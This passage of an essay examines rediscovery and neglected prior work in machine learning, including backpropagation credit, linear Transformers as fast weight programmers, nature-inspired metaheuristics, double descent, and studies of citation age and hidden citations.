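If the best of ten advisers is right 1,000 times and ε = 0.1, you can expect to be right at least 926 times without knowing at the start whom to trust.

Game theorists had a related procedure, called fictitious play, in the early 1950s. Machine learning researchers developed their own versions from the late 1980s, including the "weighted majority" algorithm and "Hedge". Others used the same rule to solve large optimization problems approximately. The versions look unlike each other because the "advisers" are often not people, or even predictions:

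| Task | What has a weight | When its share of the weight grows |
|---|---|---|
| following expert advice | each adviser | the adviser is right |
| boosting (combining many weak classifiers into a strong one) | each training example | the latest classifier gets the example wrong |
| playing a two-player game | each strategy | the strategy would have paid off |
| solving a linear program approximately | each constraint | the current solution violates the constraint |

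Arora and colleagues observe that the proofs in different fields were usually very similar and relied on an exponential quantity like the total weight above. They gave one general algorithm with one proof, and derived many of the older algorithms from it. Someone with a new problem can now get an algorithm and a guarantee by deciding what to treat as an adviser and what to treat as a payoff, which none of the separate discoveries offered. The general version is also easy to teach. Arora and colleagues wanted all algorithms students to learn it alongside standard techniques such as dynamic programming, and Beame's slides for an algorithms course, *Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, repeat their recommendation.

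This history partly supports both sides. The separate discoveries produced a range of uses that a single group might never have thought of, and comparing several versions probably made their common structure easier to see. But the unified method exists only because some people read across fields and noticed the repetition. Until then, researchers in each field had to prove much the same result for themselves.

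### Usefulness and the missing citation

The main objection to the tolerant view is that a method's usefulness explains who gets attention for it but does not excuse leaving out the inventor. Under Schmidhuber's honor code, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams deserve credit for popularizing backpropagation, but that does not reduce the credit due to Linnainmaa or Werbos. The trio's 1986 paper lists only four references and cites neither man.

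Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams did credit the related work they knew of, by Parker and LeCun. Rumelhart said in a 1995 interview that "maybe we should have done better scholarship", but added that they hadn't known there were any precursors. Hinton acknowledged in 2020 that they had failed to cite earlier inventors because they didn't know the history. Not knowing seems a fair excuse for the original omission, but it would not excuse someone who leaves out the same names today.

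Defenders of the tolerant view can accept all this, since their argument doesn't require anyone to omit a citation. The idea that credit should depend on impact is harder for them to defend. Werbos's method had little impact in the 1970s partly because professors, government employers and a journal's page limits stood in his way, none of which reflects on the quality of the idea. If credit goes to whoever makes a method work, people with fast computers, willing students and access to *Nature* will get credit that others had no chance to earn.

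### What should follow if the view is right

If ignorance of earlier work does little harm, researchers who later find that work should learn little from it that would have changed what they did. Backpropagation is hard to judge by this test. Through the 1970s, people who wanted to train hidden layers had no good way to do it, although a Finnish thesis contained a suitable method. Finding it might have saved them a decade, or they might have tried it on the slow computers of the time and given up.

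The view also implies that old and new versions usually differ in some way that matters, such as a smoother unit, a more general proof or a step that needs less computation. Researchers can test this by removing the difference and checking whether the new version loses its advantage. If it performs just as well, and people already used the old version for the same purpose, the later authors contributed at most a name and some publicity.

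## When two methods are the same

Arguments about forgotten work and missing credit usually assume that an old method and a new one are the same. One can check this by writing both in the same notation and seeing which terms don't match, or by running both and comparing their behavior. These tests can give different results, and the answer can also depend on which versions one compares, as with Yule's and Simon's models.

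### Linear attention and fast weights

Most large language models are Transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, a Transformer computes three vectors: a key k, a value v and a query q. Attention then takes the weighted average that Fokoué compared with Nadaraya and Watson's. At token t, the result is

yₜ = Σ exp(kⱼ·qₜ)vⱼ / Σ exp(kⱼ·qₜ)

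Both sums run over the tokens j read so far, and kⱼ·qₜ is the dot product of key and query. The formula omits a scaling constant. The combination of exponentials and division is called "softmax".

A network with softmax attention stores every key and value and compares each new query with all the keys, so a text twice as long takes about four times as much computation. Linear Transformers, which several groups proposed around 2020, avoid this by replacing exp(k·q) with φ(k)·φ(q), where φ is a function that turns one vector into another.

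Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that this is almost the same as a method that Schmidhuber had published in 1991. The derivation is short. Without the division, the attention sum is

yₜ = Σ vⱼ(φ(kⱼ)·φ(qₜ))

The same query appears in every term, so it can move outside the sum:

yₜ = (Σ vⱼφ(kⱼ)ᵀ)φ(qₜ)

The expression in brackets is a matrix. If we call it Wₜ, each new token simply adds one term to it:

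Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + vₜφ(kₜ)ᵀ

The output is then Wₜφ(qₜ). The network can discard the old keys and values and keep only the matrix, which stays the same size however long the text is.

Schmidhuber's 1991 system, a "fast weight programmer", consists of two networks. The weights of an ordinary network stay fixed after training. Here, a "slow" network learns in the usual way to change the "fast" weights of another network as the input arrives. From each input xₜ, it computes two vectors aₜ and bₜ, and updates the fast weights:

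Wₜ = σ(Wₜ₋₁ + aₜbₜᵀ)

The output is Wₜxₜ. If σ is the identity function, the update is the same as the linear Transformer's, with a as the value and b as the key.

To compare the two calculations, suppose that φ also leaves its input unchanged and that the network has read two tokens, with keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and values 2 and 5. The query is (0.5, 1).

- By attention, the query's dot products with the two keys are 0.5 and 1, so the output is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 6.
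- By fast weights, W is (2, 0) after the first token and (2, 5) after the second. Applying it to the query gives 2 × 0.5 + 5 × 1 = 6.

Softmax attention gives about 3.87 for the same numbers, and no choice of φ with a finite output makes the two calculations agree in general. The derivation works only if the similarity between key and query splits into a part that depends on the key and a part that depends on the query. For single numbers, the exponential is

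exp(kq) = 1 + kq + (kq)²/2 + (kq)³/6 + …

Each term splits in this way, but there are infinitely many of them, so φ would have to produce an infinitely long vector. A matrix of fixed size can only approximate softmax attention, which is why standard Transformers have to keep their old keys and values.

Even for linear Transformers, the match is incomplete. Schlag and his coauthors say that it holds "apart from normalisation", meaning the division. With the division, the output in the example is 6/1.5 = 4. The difference is small because the network can compute the divisor with the same update rule, using a value that is always 1. The 1991 system also had no φ, and it applied the fast weights directly to the input instead of computing a separate query.

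The linear Transformer's update rule is exactly equivalent to the 1991 system's once σ and φ are dropped. The complete linear Transformer adds a few steps to this rule. Standard Transformers share with the 1991 system only the idea of storing pairs of keys and values and retrieving them by similarity. The derivation is therefore not enough to support the wider claim that Schmidhuber invented the Transformer in 1991.

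The 1991 system also has prior art under the same kind of comparison. Karl Steinbuch in 1961, Teuvo Kohonen in 1972 and John Hopfield in 1982 all described memories that store associations by adding up products of vectors. Schlag and colleagues reply that those systems used fixed rules to link patterns supplied to them, while the 1991 system learned which patterns to store. This distinction seems fair, but it means that a shared formula isn't enough to make two systems the same. Anyone who defends the 1991 system this way should also ask what the linear Transformer added to it.

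The comparison was useful regardless of who deserves the credit. At most d vectors with d entries can all be at right angles to each other, so a fast weight matrix can reliably store only d associations without interference. Suppose a third token in the example has the key (1, 1) and the value 7. The matrix becomes (9, 12), and the query (1, 0), which used to return 2, now returns 9. Schlag and his coauthors point out that Paul Smolensky had already analyzed this kind of interference in 1990, calling the keys "roles" and the values "fillers", and that many of his results carry over to linear Transformers.

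They also borrowed a remedy from Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff's "delta rule" of 1960. Suppose the third token instead has the key (1, 0) and the value 3, which should replace the earlier value of 2. Plain addition makes the matrix (5, 5), so the query (1, 0) returns 5, the sum of the old and new values. Under the delta rule, the network first looks up the current value and adds only the difference, so the query returns 3. In the full method, the network also learns how strongly to overwrite each old value. Schlag and his coauthors found that the method helped in translation, language modeling, and an artificial retrieval task.

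### Algorithms named after animals

Metaheuristics are general search procedures for optimization problems, and many of them imitate something in nature. In particle swarm optimization, proposed in 1995 and inspired by flocks of birds, each candidate solution is a "particle" that moves through the space of possible solutions, pulled toward the best point it has found and the best point its neighbors have found. An evolution strategy, which dates from around 1970, instead combines existing solutions, changes the results at random, and keeps the best ones.

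Researchers have published so many metaheuristics based on new metaphors that there is an online catalog of them, the Evolutionary Computation Bestiary. Its entries include algorithms inspired by football, reincarnation, chickens and zombies. In *Exposing the grey wolf, moth-flame, whale, firefly, bat, and antlion algorithms*, Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle (2022) write that checking even most of these algorithms for novelty would be very difficult because there are so many and more keep appearing.

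In one of the earliest formal comparisons, Dennis Weyland proved in 2010 that harmony search, an algorithm modeled on musicians improvising, is a special case of an evolution strategy. Harmony search keeps a memory of good solutions. To make a new one, it usually copies each component from a randomly chosen solution in the memory, which is recombination because the components can come from different solutions. It sometimes adjusts a copied component slightly, and occasionally picks a random value instead of copying, and both of these are mutation. If the new solution is better than the worst one in the memory, it replaces that one, which is a standard form of selection.

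Camacho-Villalón and colleagues rewrote six algorithms and older ones in ordinary mathematical language, then compared the six with the older ones term by term. The papers that introduced the six had almost 28,000 citations in total on Google Scholar by June 2022.

| Algorithm | Citations | Closest older methods | A difference that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey wolf | 8,468 | two versions of particle swarm | every solution follows the same three leaders |
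| whale | 5,407 | two versions of particle swarm | switches between three update rules |
| bat | 5,201 | particle swarm and simulated annealing | lowers the chance of accepting a solution only after accepting one |
| firefly | 4,317 | three versions of particle swarm | attraction depends on distance |
| moth-flame | 2,376 | one version of particle swarm | a ranking decides which solution each one follows |
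| antlion | 2,096 | evolution strategy | mutates before recombining |

Some of these matches are very close. The bat algorithm's movement rule is the standard particle swarm rule with two parameters set so that a particle keeps all of its previous velocity and ignores the best point it has found itself. The bat algorithm also sometimes tries a random point near the best solution and accepts it with a probability that falls over time. Simulated annealing, a method from 1983, already used a falling acceptance probability.

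The antlion algorithm uses a random walk to represent ants wandering over sand. The walk adds up many random steps of +1 or −1, and such sums approximately follow a normal distribution, so a single draw from that distribution would serve the same purpose with much less computation. The whale and moth-flame algorithms share a formula. Seyedali Mirjalili used it for moths spiraling around a lamp, and a year later he and a coauthor used it for the spirals of bubbles that humpback whales make when hunting.

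Camacho-Villalón and his coauthors conclude that none of the six algorithms contains a new idea, and they use headings such as "The bat algorithm is PSO" (particle swarm optimization). The headings overstate the analysis. For example, they found no particle swarm algorithm with the same ranking rule as the moth-flame algorithm, although evolutionary algorithms had long used rankings for a similar purpose. An algorithm can also combine old parts in a new way. On the scale, harmony search is a special case, while most of the six share only an idea and some identical parts with the older methods.

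The critics accept nature as a source of ideas, and one of them, Marco Dorigo, introduced ant colony optimization in the early 1990s. They also give a good example of how to respond when a new method matches an older one. Dan Simon introduced biogeography-based optimization in 2008, and three years later he and his coauthors showed that it generalizes a type of genetic algorithm from the 1960s. Under Schmidhuber's honor code, an author who learns about earlier work should do the same.

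Inventors of new metaheuristics often defend them by citing the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, which cannot show whether a new method differs from an old one. According to the theorems, all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so no existing method can be best for everything. One 2021 paper used this argument to introduce an algorithm based on Ali Baba and the forty thieves, but the theorems apply equally to that algorithm. They also assume a finite set of possible solutions, while many of the new algorithms are meant for continuous problems.

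### The firefly algorithm in detail

In the firefly algorithm, better solutions are "brighter", and each firefly moves toward every brighter one in turn. When firefly i moves toward firefly j, its new position is

xᵢ + β₀exp(−γr²)(xⱼ − xᵢ) + α(ε − ½)

Here r is the distance between the two fireflies, β₀ is the attraction at zero distance, and γ controls how quickly the attraction fades with distance. The last term adds noise, where ε is a random number between 0 and 1 and α sets the size of the noise.

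As γ goes to 0, exp(−γr²) goes to 1, so the attraction is equally strong at every distance. Xin-She Yang, who invented the algorithm, described this limit himself as an idealized sky in which light does not fade. Now suppose also that only the best firefly, at position g, attracts the others. The new position is then

xᵢ + β₀(g − xᵢ) + α(ε − ½)

which is the same as

(1 − β₀)xᵢ + β₀g + α(ε − ½)

This is exactly the update rule of accelerated particle swarm optimization, a simplified form of particle swarm optimization that doesn't store each particle's best point. For example, if a solution is at 4, the best one is at 0, β₀ is 0.2 and there is no noise, both rules move the solution to 3.2.

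The derivation changes the firefly algorithm in two ways. It takes the parameter γ to a limit, and it lets only the best firefly attract the others, which no value of γ can do. Accelerated particle swarm is therefore exactly equivalent to this modified version, the "accelerated" firefly algorithm, but strictly speaking it is not a special case of the original. The original is closer to a "fully informed" particle swarm, where each particle responds to all its neighbors, except that fireflies respond only to better ones.

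### Comparing behavior instead of formulas

Fister, Hozjan and colleagues (2026) object in *Framework for identifying the equivalence between Nature-Inspired Metaheuristics* that critics call two algorithms the same without checking how either behaves. They propose calling two algorithms equivalent if records of their behavior differ by less than 1%, a definition that they present as a theorem.

The record of a run is a list of numbers. Four numbers for each generation describe the population, including its average quality and how spread out it is. Four more for each individual describe its path, such as how far it traveled and how directly. With 500 generations and 20 individuals, that makes 2,080 numbers. Fister and colleagues compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists are proportional.

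Each test compares a reference algorithm with an imitator. Both start from the same random population, and a separate program searches for the parameter settings with which the imitator best reproduces the reference run. Fister and his coauthors did this for 151 starting populations, trying 10,000 settings for each, so every comparison took about 1.5 million runs. The task was always to maximize a simple function of ten variables, −Σx².

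The accelerated versions of particle swarm and firefly matched perfectly, with a similarity of 1.0000. This mainly confirms that the framework works, since the two update formulas are the same. The other average similarities all fell short of the 0.99 needed for equivalence:

| Reference algorithm | Imitated by accelerated particle swarm | Imitated by particle swarm | Imitated by bat | Imitated by firefly |
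|---|---|---|---|---|
| accelerated particle swarm | – | 0.976 | 0.823 | 0.206 |
| particle swarm | 0.986 | – | 0.957 | 0.183 |
| bat | 0.907 | 0.727 | – | 0.436 |

These results don't refute the algebra, because the search never tried the settings that the algebra calls for. It kept γ between 0.1 and 1, but the firefly formula turns into the simpler one only as γ goes to 0. This restriction probably mattered a great deal. When the firefly algorithm imitated accelerated particle swarm, its solutions scored about −6,270 on average, which puts them roughly 79 units from the best point. At γ = 0.1, two fireflies only 20 units apart attract each other with a strength of β₀ × exp(−40), which is practically zero. So the fireflies were probably moving almost at random, close to the opposite limit, where γ is infinite. (These scores say little about how good the algorithm is, because the program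 chose its parameters to maximize similarity instead of performance.)

The comparison between bat and particle swarm has the same problem. To reproduce the bat algorithm's movement rule, a particle must keep all of its velocity and have no pull toward its own best point. The search covered only settings where the particle kept 40% to 90% of its velocity and the coefficient for that pull was at least 1.5. Fister and his coauthors acknowledge that the two algorithms can behave equivalently with the bat algorithm's two extra components switched off and one of the particle swarm coefficients set to zero.

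Matching behavior was also hard to obtain because an algorithm includes more than its movement formula. When Fister and his coauthors gave the firefly algorithm a rule for keeping the better of an old and a new solution, its average similarity to particle swarm rose from 0.18 to 0.71. The critics' formulas can easily omit such a difference, which matters to anyone who runs the programs.

The algebra shows that the formulas coincide under certain conditions, whatever the problem. The experiments show whether two particular programs, with their parameters kept within particular limits, behave the same way on one problem. If they don't, that is weak evidence of novelty, because ordinary particle swarm and its own accelerated version also fail to match each other. A match on one smooth function would be weak evidence of equivalence, since the algorithms might behave differently on a harder problem.

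The experiments do support the narrower complaint that it is careless to say "A is B" without stating the conditions. But Fister and his coauthors don't defend the many new metaphors either. They expected the metaphors to have shaped several components of the algorithms, and rejected that hypothesis after finding that the metaphors mainly affected the movement formulas, which all had a similar structure. The experiments also don't count against the proposal by Camacho-Villalón and his coauthors that journals publish a metaphor-based algorithm only if the paper describes it in standard terms and shows that the metaphor led to a useful new idea.

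### The prehistory of double descent

The same questions arise about results. Statistics textbooks teach that a model's error on new data follows a U-shaped curve as the model grows. The error first falls because a larger model can capture more of the real pattern, then rises because the model starts to fit the noise in its training data. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and three coauthors showed that the error often peaks when the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example perfectly, and then falls again. They called this "double descent".

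A small example shows why there is a peak. Suppose the correct prediction is always 0, but the single training example has the label 1 because of noise. A model with one input and one weight has to fit it. If the input is 0.1, the only weight that fits is 10, and the model then predicts 10 for a later input of 1. Now add a second input, which is 1 in the training example. Many pairs of weights fit, and the smallest pair is about (0.099, 0.990). If both inputs are later 1, the model predicts about 1.09, which is still wrong but much closer to 0. The extra parameter let the model fit the noise with small weights instead of one large one.

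Choosing the smallest weights that fit in this way is an old technique, known as minimum-norm regression or the pseudo-inverse solution. Belkin and his coauthors offered reasons for the "historical absence" of double descent, but Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, a letter to the same journal, replied that earlier researchers had not overlooked it:

- In 1989 Vallet and colleagues demonstrated the peak in experiments with artificial data.
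- In 1990 Manfred Opper and colleagues, who were physicists, proved that in certain settings with very large models, the error falls as soon as one moves away from the peak.
- In 1998 Marina Skurichina and Robert Duin found that adding purely random inputs to a model at the peak could improve it.
- In 2000 Duin published curves for real data that look much like those of 2019.

Some of this work used a different horizontal axis. Vallet and colleagues varied the number of training examples and kept the model's size fixed, while Belkin and his coauthors varied the model's size and kept the number of examples fixed. Loog and colleagues argue that the ratio of examples to parameters is what matters, and many of the physics papers plotted that ratio directly. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) still warns against confusing the two kinds of curve. Researchers now call double descent "sample-wise"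 when the number of examples varies and "model-wise" when the model's size varies. Duin's 2000 paper is the closest precedent because it varied the number of inputs to the model.

It is less clear how far the older results apply to neural networks. Linear regression has one parameter per input, so its error can peak in only one place. A neural network usually has far more parameters than inputs. When it learns from noisy data, its error can peak twice, once when the number of examples is close to the number of inputs and again when it is close to the number of parameters. The older linear theory describes the first peak better than the second.

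Loog and his coauthors concede that the 2019 findings go "significantly" beyond minimum-norm regression, since they include two-layer neural networks and random forests, which combine many decision trees. The reply from Belkin's side, *REPLY TO LOOG ET AL* (2020), is subtitled "Looking beyond the peaking phenomenon". The older name, "peaking", draws attention to the high-error region in the middle of the curve, while "double descent" highlights the improvement after it, which matters more to anyone deciding whether to build a very large model.

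Belkin, Hsu and Xu later studied minimum-norm regression in two simple models. They proved that the error becomes infinite around the point where the number of parameters equals the number of examples, then falls as parameters are added. Vallet, Opper and Duin had studied the same kind of model, so this work was closer to the older literature than Belkin's earlier work was.

The name "double descent" spread without references to the earlier work. The blog post *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*, a summary for people interested in AI safety, said that Belkin and his coauthors "first discovered" the phenomenon. More recent papers often mention the earlier work but disagree about where it began. Demyanenko et al. (2024) call the 2019 finding a "rediscovery" and cite a 1995 publication by Opper, while *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) cites one from 1989. The 2025 paper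 also shows double descent in a linear model, as evidence that it isn't specific to deep learning.

For minimum-norm regression, the old and new findings are the same result under different names. The older finding is a special case of the broader 2019 claim, but that claim rests largely on experiments, and changing a parameter in Opper's proof does not give the behavior of a random forest. Belkin and his coauthors rediscovered the peak in linear models and added evidence that it occurs much more widely.

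According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), common training practices such as stopping early can remove the double descent peak in practice, which may be why studies of how language models improve with size generally don't find one. Vallet and colleagues had already shown in 1989 that regularization, which discourages large weights, helps near the peak. The 2025 paper still credits double descent with inspiring new methods and leading researchers to reconsider some basic assumptions about deep learning, which the older papers on peaking had not done.

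## How often it happens

Measuring how often machine learning papers repeat earlier work would require taking a random sample of papers and searching for earlier equivalents of each one. Nobody appears to have done this for papers by human researchers. Critics have examined algorithms named after animals more thoroughly than any other area, but they chose famous examples rather than a random sample. The available evidence is two partial counts of repetition, both from 2026, and a larger body of research on what authors cite.

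### Two partial counts

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to giving a rate, although its main question was whether language models choose the same research ideas as people do. The researchers compared AI-written proposals with 1,136 human-written papers from 2026 on automated research, the use of AI to do science. They checked each of these papers against 30,264 papers from 2025 or earlier. A search program picked the five earlier papers with the most similar titles and abstracts, and a language model judged which parts of the new paper's idea already appeared in any of them.

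| Part of the idea | Share of 2026 papers with an earlier match |
|---|---|
| motivation | 37.1% |
| problem | 19.1% |
| approach | 3.4% |
| research plan | 3.0% |

About 39 of the 1,136 papers therefore took an approach that an earlier paper had already described. Some of these were follow-ups by the same research group, and Zhong and colleagues didn't check whether the new paper cited the old one, so the count includes papers that weren't rediscoveries. But it misses others, because an abstract leaves out most of a method's details and five candidates are not many. The collection also grew out of citations to about twenty landmark papers on automated research, so it probably lacks most of the statistics and control theory papers that might describe an older equivalent.

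Zhong and colleagues also compared the 2026 papers with one another. Their overlap score, which combines all parts of an idea and gives more weight to rare matches, was 10.5% among the 2026 papers and 10.3% between those papers and earlier ones. Researchers in a busy area may therefore repeat each other's current work about as much as they repeat older work.

Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, compared passages instead of whole ideas. In each of eight subjects, including machine learning, they compared 300 papers from each year from 2015 to 2025 with 3,000 papers from the preceding five years. Their software looked for pairs of 160-word passages that were very close in meaning but shared no author and no run of five identical words.

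In 2025, 25.2% of papers contained at least one such passage. The average share of a paper's text with a match had risen by then to 1.34%, from 0.43% in 2015–2020. Doron-Arad and Mossel found that the later paper cited the earlier one in only 5.3% of the matched pairs.

The 25.2% figure may overstate the problem, because a matching passage may be just a standard description of a standard technique. When Doron-Arad and Mossel had a language model reduce each passage to its main idea, only 614 of 9,943 pairs stated the same one. Even if each of the 614 came from a different paper, that would be 2.3% of the 26,400 papers in the study. Doron-Arad and Mossel also suspect that some of the increase comes from authors writing with language models, which tend to produce conventional phrases.

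A wider search would find more matches, since 3,000 papers are a tiny part of five years' literature. It would also have to go back further, because a five-year search would have missed Linnainmaa's thesis, which was sixteen years old when Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published their paper in *Nature*.

### How old the cited papers are

Researchers have studied the age of citations much more than how often known methods are repeated. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) examined 71,568 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive for natural language processing research. About 62% of the works these papers cited were from the previous five years, and about 17% were more than ten years old. The papers most often cited work that was one year old.

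The share of references at least ten years old rose to about 30% in 2014, then fell to about 17.5% in 2021, a record low. Bibliographies grew by about 42% over the same seven years. A paper with 20 references in 2014 would have had about six old ones, and the equivalent paper in 2021 would have had about five out of 28. Most of the fall therefore came from adding recent references rather than dropping old ones.

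Singh and colleagues use the term "citational amnesia" for the tendency not to cite enough relevant good work from the past. They say they can't measure it, because only an expert can judge what is enough, relevant or good. But they find that since about 2000, the most cited NLP papers have tended to cite work from the narrowest range of years, and they worry that new researchers will imitate these papers.

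Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, asked whether NLP was unusual. They collected about 300,000 preprints from 15 arXiv categories, covering 2013 to 2022, and calculated the average citation age in each. These are some of the results, in years:

| Category | 2013 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| artificial intelligence | 17.6 | 7.2 |
| machine learning | 10.9 | 7.6 |
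| language processing | 10.9 | 6.2 |
| computer vision | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| data structures and algorithms | 13.0 | 14.2 |
| statistical methodology | 13.3 | 14.7 |
| partial differential equations | 14.9 | 17.2 |

Across the four AI categories in the first four rows, the average age of cited work fell from above 12 years to below 7. Much of this drop came from the "artificial intelligence" category, which started so high. Without it, the average fell from 10.5 years to 6.6. In machine learning, the average fell by 30%. By 2022, statistical methodology papers cited work almost twice as old, on average, as machine learning papers did.

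Nguyen and Eger also report that only 3.4% of the references in NLP papers from 2022 were at least ten years old. This is hard to reconcile with the average reference age of 6.2 years they report, or with the 17.5% that Singh and colleagues found for 2021, so Nguyen and Eger's averages are probably more reliable than their shares of old references.

*Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) compared citation age across 20 fields from 1980 to 2023, along with NLP and machine learning as separate subfields. It used a 1% sample of a database of about 240 million papers, with at least 30,000 papers per field. Over the whole period, NLP had the lowest average citation age, at 9.4 years, and machine learning had 9.6. Medicine and engineering were between those two, so a low citation age is not unique to AI. Mathematics had 11.5 years and history 14.9.

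Wahle and colleagues found that NLP papers have cited older work less since 2015, down 12.8% from the peak. They describe this figure both as a fall in citation age and as a fall in the share of citations over ten years old. In machine learning the fall was 5.5%, much smaller than in Nguyen and Eger's data. Wahle and colleagues also found smaller declines in many other fields, including mathematics, where Nguyen and Eger saw citation age rise. The samples may explain the difference, since Nguyen and Eger looked at preprints from one branch of mathematics.

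### What growth does to citation age

Nguyen and Eger argue that when a field produces new work as quickly as AI does, the age of the papers it cites naturally falls, so they don't think AI researchers have become forgetful. Submissions to the main NLP conference rose from 664 in 2013 to 3,378 in 2022. Wahle and colleagues reply that growth in publication doesn't directly drive the decline in the age of citations.

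A small example shows how growth could have this effect. Suppose that a field has published 100 papers in each of the last four years, and that authors cite them at random. The average cited paper is 2.5 years old. Now suppose instead that output doubled every year, so that the field published 100 papers four years ago, then 200, 400 and 800. The average age is

(100 × 4 + 200 × 3 + 400 × 2 + 800 × 1) / 1,500 ≈ 1.7 years

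although authors have nothing against old papers and still choose at random.

The effect is much larger over a longer period. If authors cite at random from the last twenty years of papers, the average cited paper is 10.5 years old when annual output is constant and 3.4 years old when output doubles every two years. The share of citations to papers more than ten years old drops from 50% to 3%. Doubling every two years is realistic, since arXiv's machine learning category grew about twentyfold between 2013 and 2022.

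However, steady growth keeps citation age low but constant. If output has always doubled every year, the mix of old and new papers is the same each year, and so is their average age. Citation age falls only while growth is speeding up, which roughly fits Nguyen and Eger's data. Their count of new machine learning preprints rose by 6% in 2014, doubled in 2018, and rose by 5% in 2022. Citation age in that category fell until about 2020 and then stayed at around 7.6 years.

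Their counts imply, roughly, that a 2022 machine learning paper citing the category's preprints from 2013 to 2021 at random would have had an average citation age of about 2.8 years. The actual average was 7.6 years, which suggests that authors still made a considerable effort to cite older work, or at least kept citing the same classics.

Wahle and colleagues tried to remove the effect of growth by dividing each field's citation age by the logarithm of the number of papers it published that year. NLP still showed a decline, of 10.4%. But this correction goes in the wrong direction. If growth lowers citation age, a correction should raise the figures for years with many papers, whereas dividing by a larger number lowers them.

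Their correlations between citation age and the number of papers per year are more informative. In the 2010s, citation age was lower in years with more papers, both in NLP (a correlation of −0.47) and in machine learning (−0.50), as Nguyen and Eger would expect. But in the 2000s both correlations were strongly positive (0.65 and 0.75), as was the correlation in psychology in the 2010s (0.76). Growth in the number of papers therefore doesn't always lower citation age, although slow or steady growth wouldn't be expected to.

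Growth therefore probably explains a large part of the fall in AI, though neither paper shows how much. A better test would compare the age of each paper's references with the age of everything its authors could have cited. Even if growth explained the whole fall, older work would still be easier to miss than before, because a researcher who has time to read 50 papers a year will come across fewer old ones when most of the literature is new.

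All three studies end in 2023 or earlier, so they cover little of the period since researchers began using language models to search and write.

### Citations to other fields

Many of the rediscoveries described so far crossed fields, so how widely authors read also matters. In *We are Who We Cite* (2023), Wahle, Ruas and colleagues classified 3.1 million citations from 76,745 NLP papers by field. Computer science received 81.8% of them, linguistics 7.6%, mathematics 2.8%, psychology 2.6% and sociology 1.0%. Computer science's share rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020.

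They summarized the spread of citations over fields with an index:

1 − Σ p²

where p is the share of citations that go to a field, and the sum runs over all fields. The index is the chance that two citations picked at random go to different fields. It would be 0 if NLP papers cited only computer science, and 0.5 if they divided their citations equally between two fields. For NLP it fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022.

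NLP papers also cite psychology less than one might expect, given that psychologists have long studied language. Psychology's share of their citations is 5 percentage points below its average share across 23 fields.

This narrowing may also have contributed to the fall in citation age. *Citation Amnesia* reports that the computer science NLP papers cite is mostly four to ten years old, while the work they cite from other fields is more often ten to twenty. Cited work from mathematics and linguistics averages about 13 years old. Replacing a linguistics citation with a computer science one therefore usually lowers the average age of a paper's references.

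The classification records the cited paper's field, not where its ideas came from. If a statistical method reaches NLP through a machine learning paper, a citation to that paper counts toward computer science. The figures also cover only NLP, which has unusually close ties to linguistics, and other branches of machine learning may cite outside fields more or less often.

### Hidden citations

Meng and colleagues developed an automatic method to count cases of Merton's "obliteration by incorporation". Their program searched the text around citations for phrases that almost always refer to a single topic, such as "quantum discord" in physics. It then identified the original papers on each topic. If a paper uses the phrase but cites none of the originals, it contains a hidden citation. The program found 90% of the original papers that specialists named for a sample of topics.

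Meng and colleagues identified 343 topics in physics with hidden citations, where researchers mention an idea without citing its source. On average, the original papers had 0.98 hidden citations for every ordinary one, so counting only ordinary citations misses about half of the credit. The more often researchers mentioned a topic, the less likely they were to cite its source. Meng and colleagues found similar patterns in computer science. Examples include the Kalman filter, which updates an estimate as new measurements arrive, and deep reinforcement learning, which is much newer.

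For most of the topics that Meng and colleagues examined closely, about 60% of papers with a hidden citation cited a later work that cited the original, often a textbook, a review or an application. Citing these newer works lowers citation age even when authors know where an idea came from.

Hidden citations are in one sense the opposite of rediscovery, because an author who writes "Kalman filter" knows the method exists and isn't claiming to have invented it. The program also can't detect relabeling, because it searches for the established name, which a relabeled method doesn't have.

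For 79% of the original papers, the name researchers now use for the idea doesn't appear in the title or abstract, usually because other people named the idea later. Searching titles and abstracts for that name will therefore often miss the original paper, which helps explain why people overlook earlier work.

### Why a young bibliography proves little

A paper that cites mostly recent work may be entirely original. For example, a paper about an unexpected failure in last year's language models may have few older papers to cite, and adding ten references from the 1970s would not make it more original.

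Citing old papers doesn't prevent authors from repeating earlier work. They can cite dozens of classics from their own field and still miss the relevant paper in a field they don't read. The multiple discoveries on Ogburn and Thomas's list date from a time when scientists had far fewer new papers to distract them. The overlooked paper may also be recent. Researchers kept reinventing the same beamforming method over two decades, so some of the papers they missed were probably only a few years old.

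It is still plausible that authors who read less old work repeat more of it. Researchers could test this by comparing how often papers that cite mostly recent work and papers that cite mostly older work turn out to have earlier equivalents. None of the citation studies did this, so there is no way yet to convert a citation age into a rate of rediscovery.

### How to measure the rate

To estimate the rate, a study could randomly sample 1,000 papers accepted by NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in one year. A much smaller sample would give a very imprecise estimate of something rare. For example, *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) found "tortured phrases", odd rewordings of standard terms, in two of 101 sampled papers, so the true rate could be anywhere between 0.2% and 7%. If 30 of 1,000 papers repeated earlier work, the range would be roughly 2% to 4%.

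The next step is to find candidates for each paper. Björnson hoped in 2019 that machine learning would eventually help with such searches, and it now can. *OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model picks out up to three contributions that a paper claims, restates them in general terms, and writes several differently worded queries for each. The system narrows down the results, from 2,328 to 73 papers in one example, and then compares the full texts. Zhang and colleagues have run it on more than 500 submissions to ICLR 2026, but they chose highly rated ones, so the results can't be generalized to all submissions.

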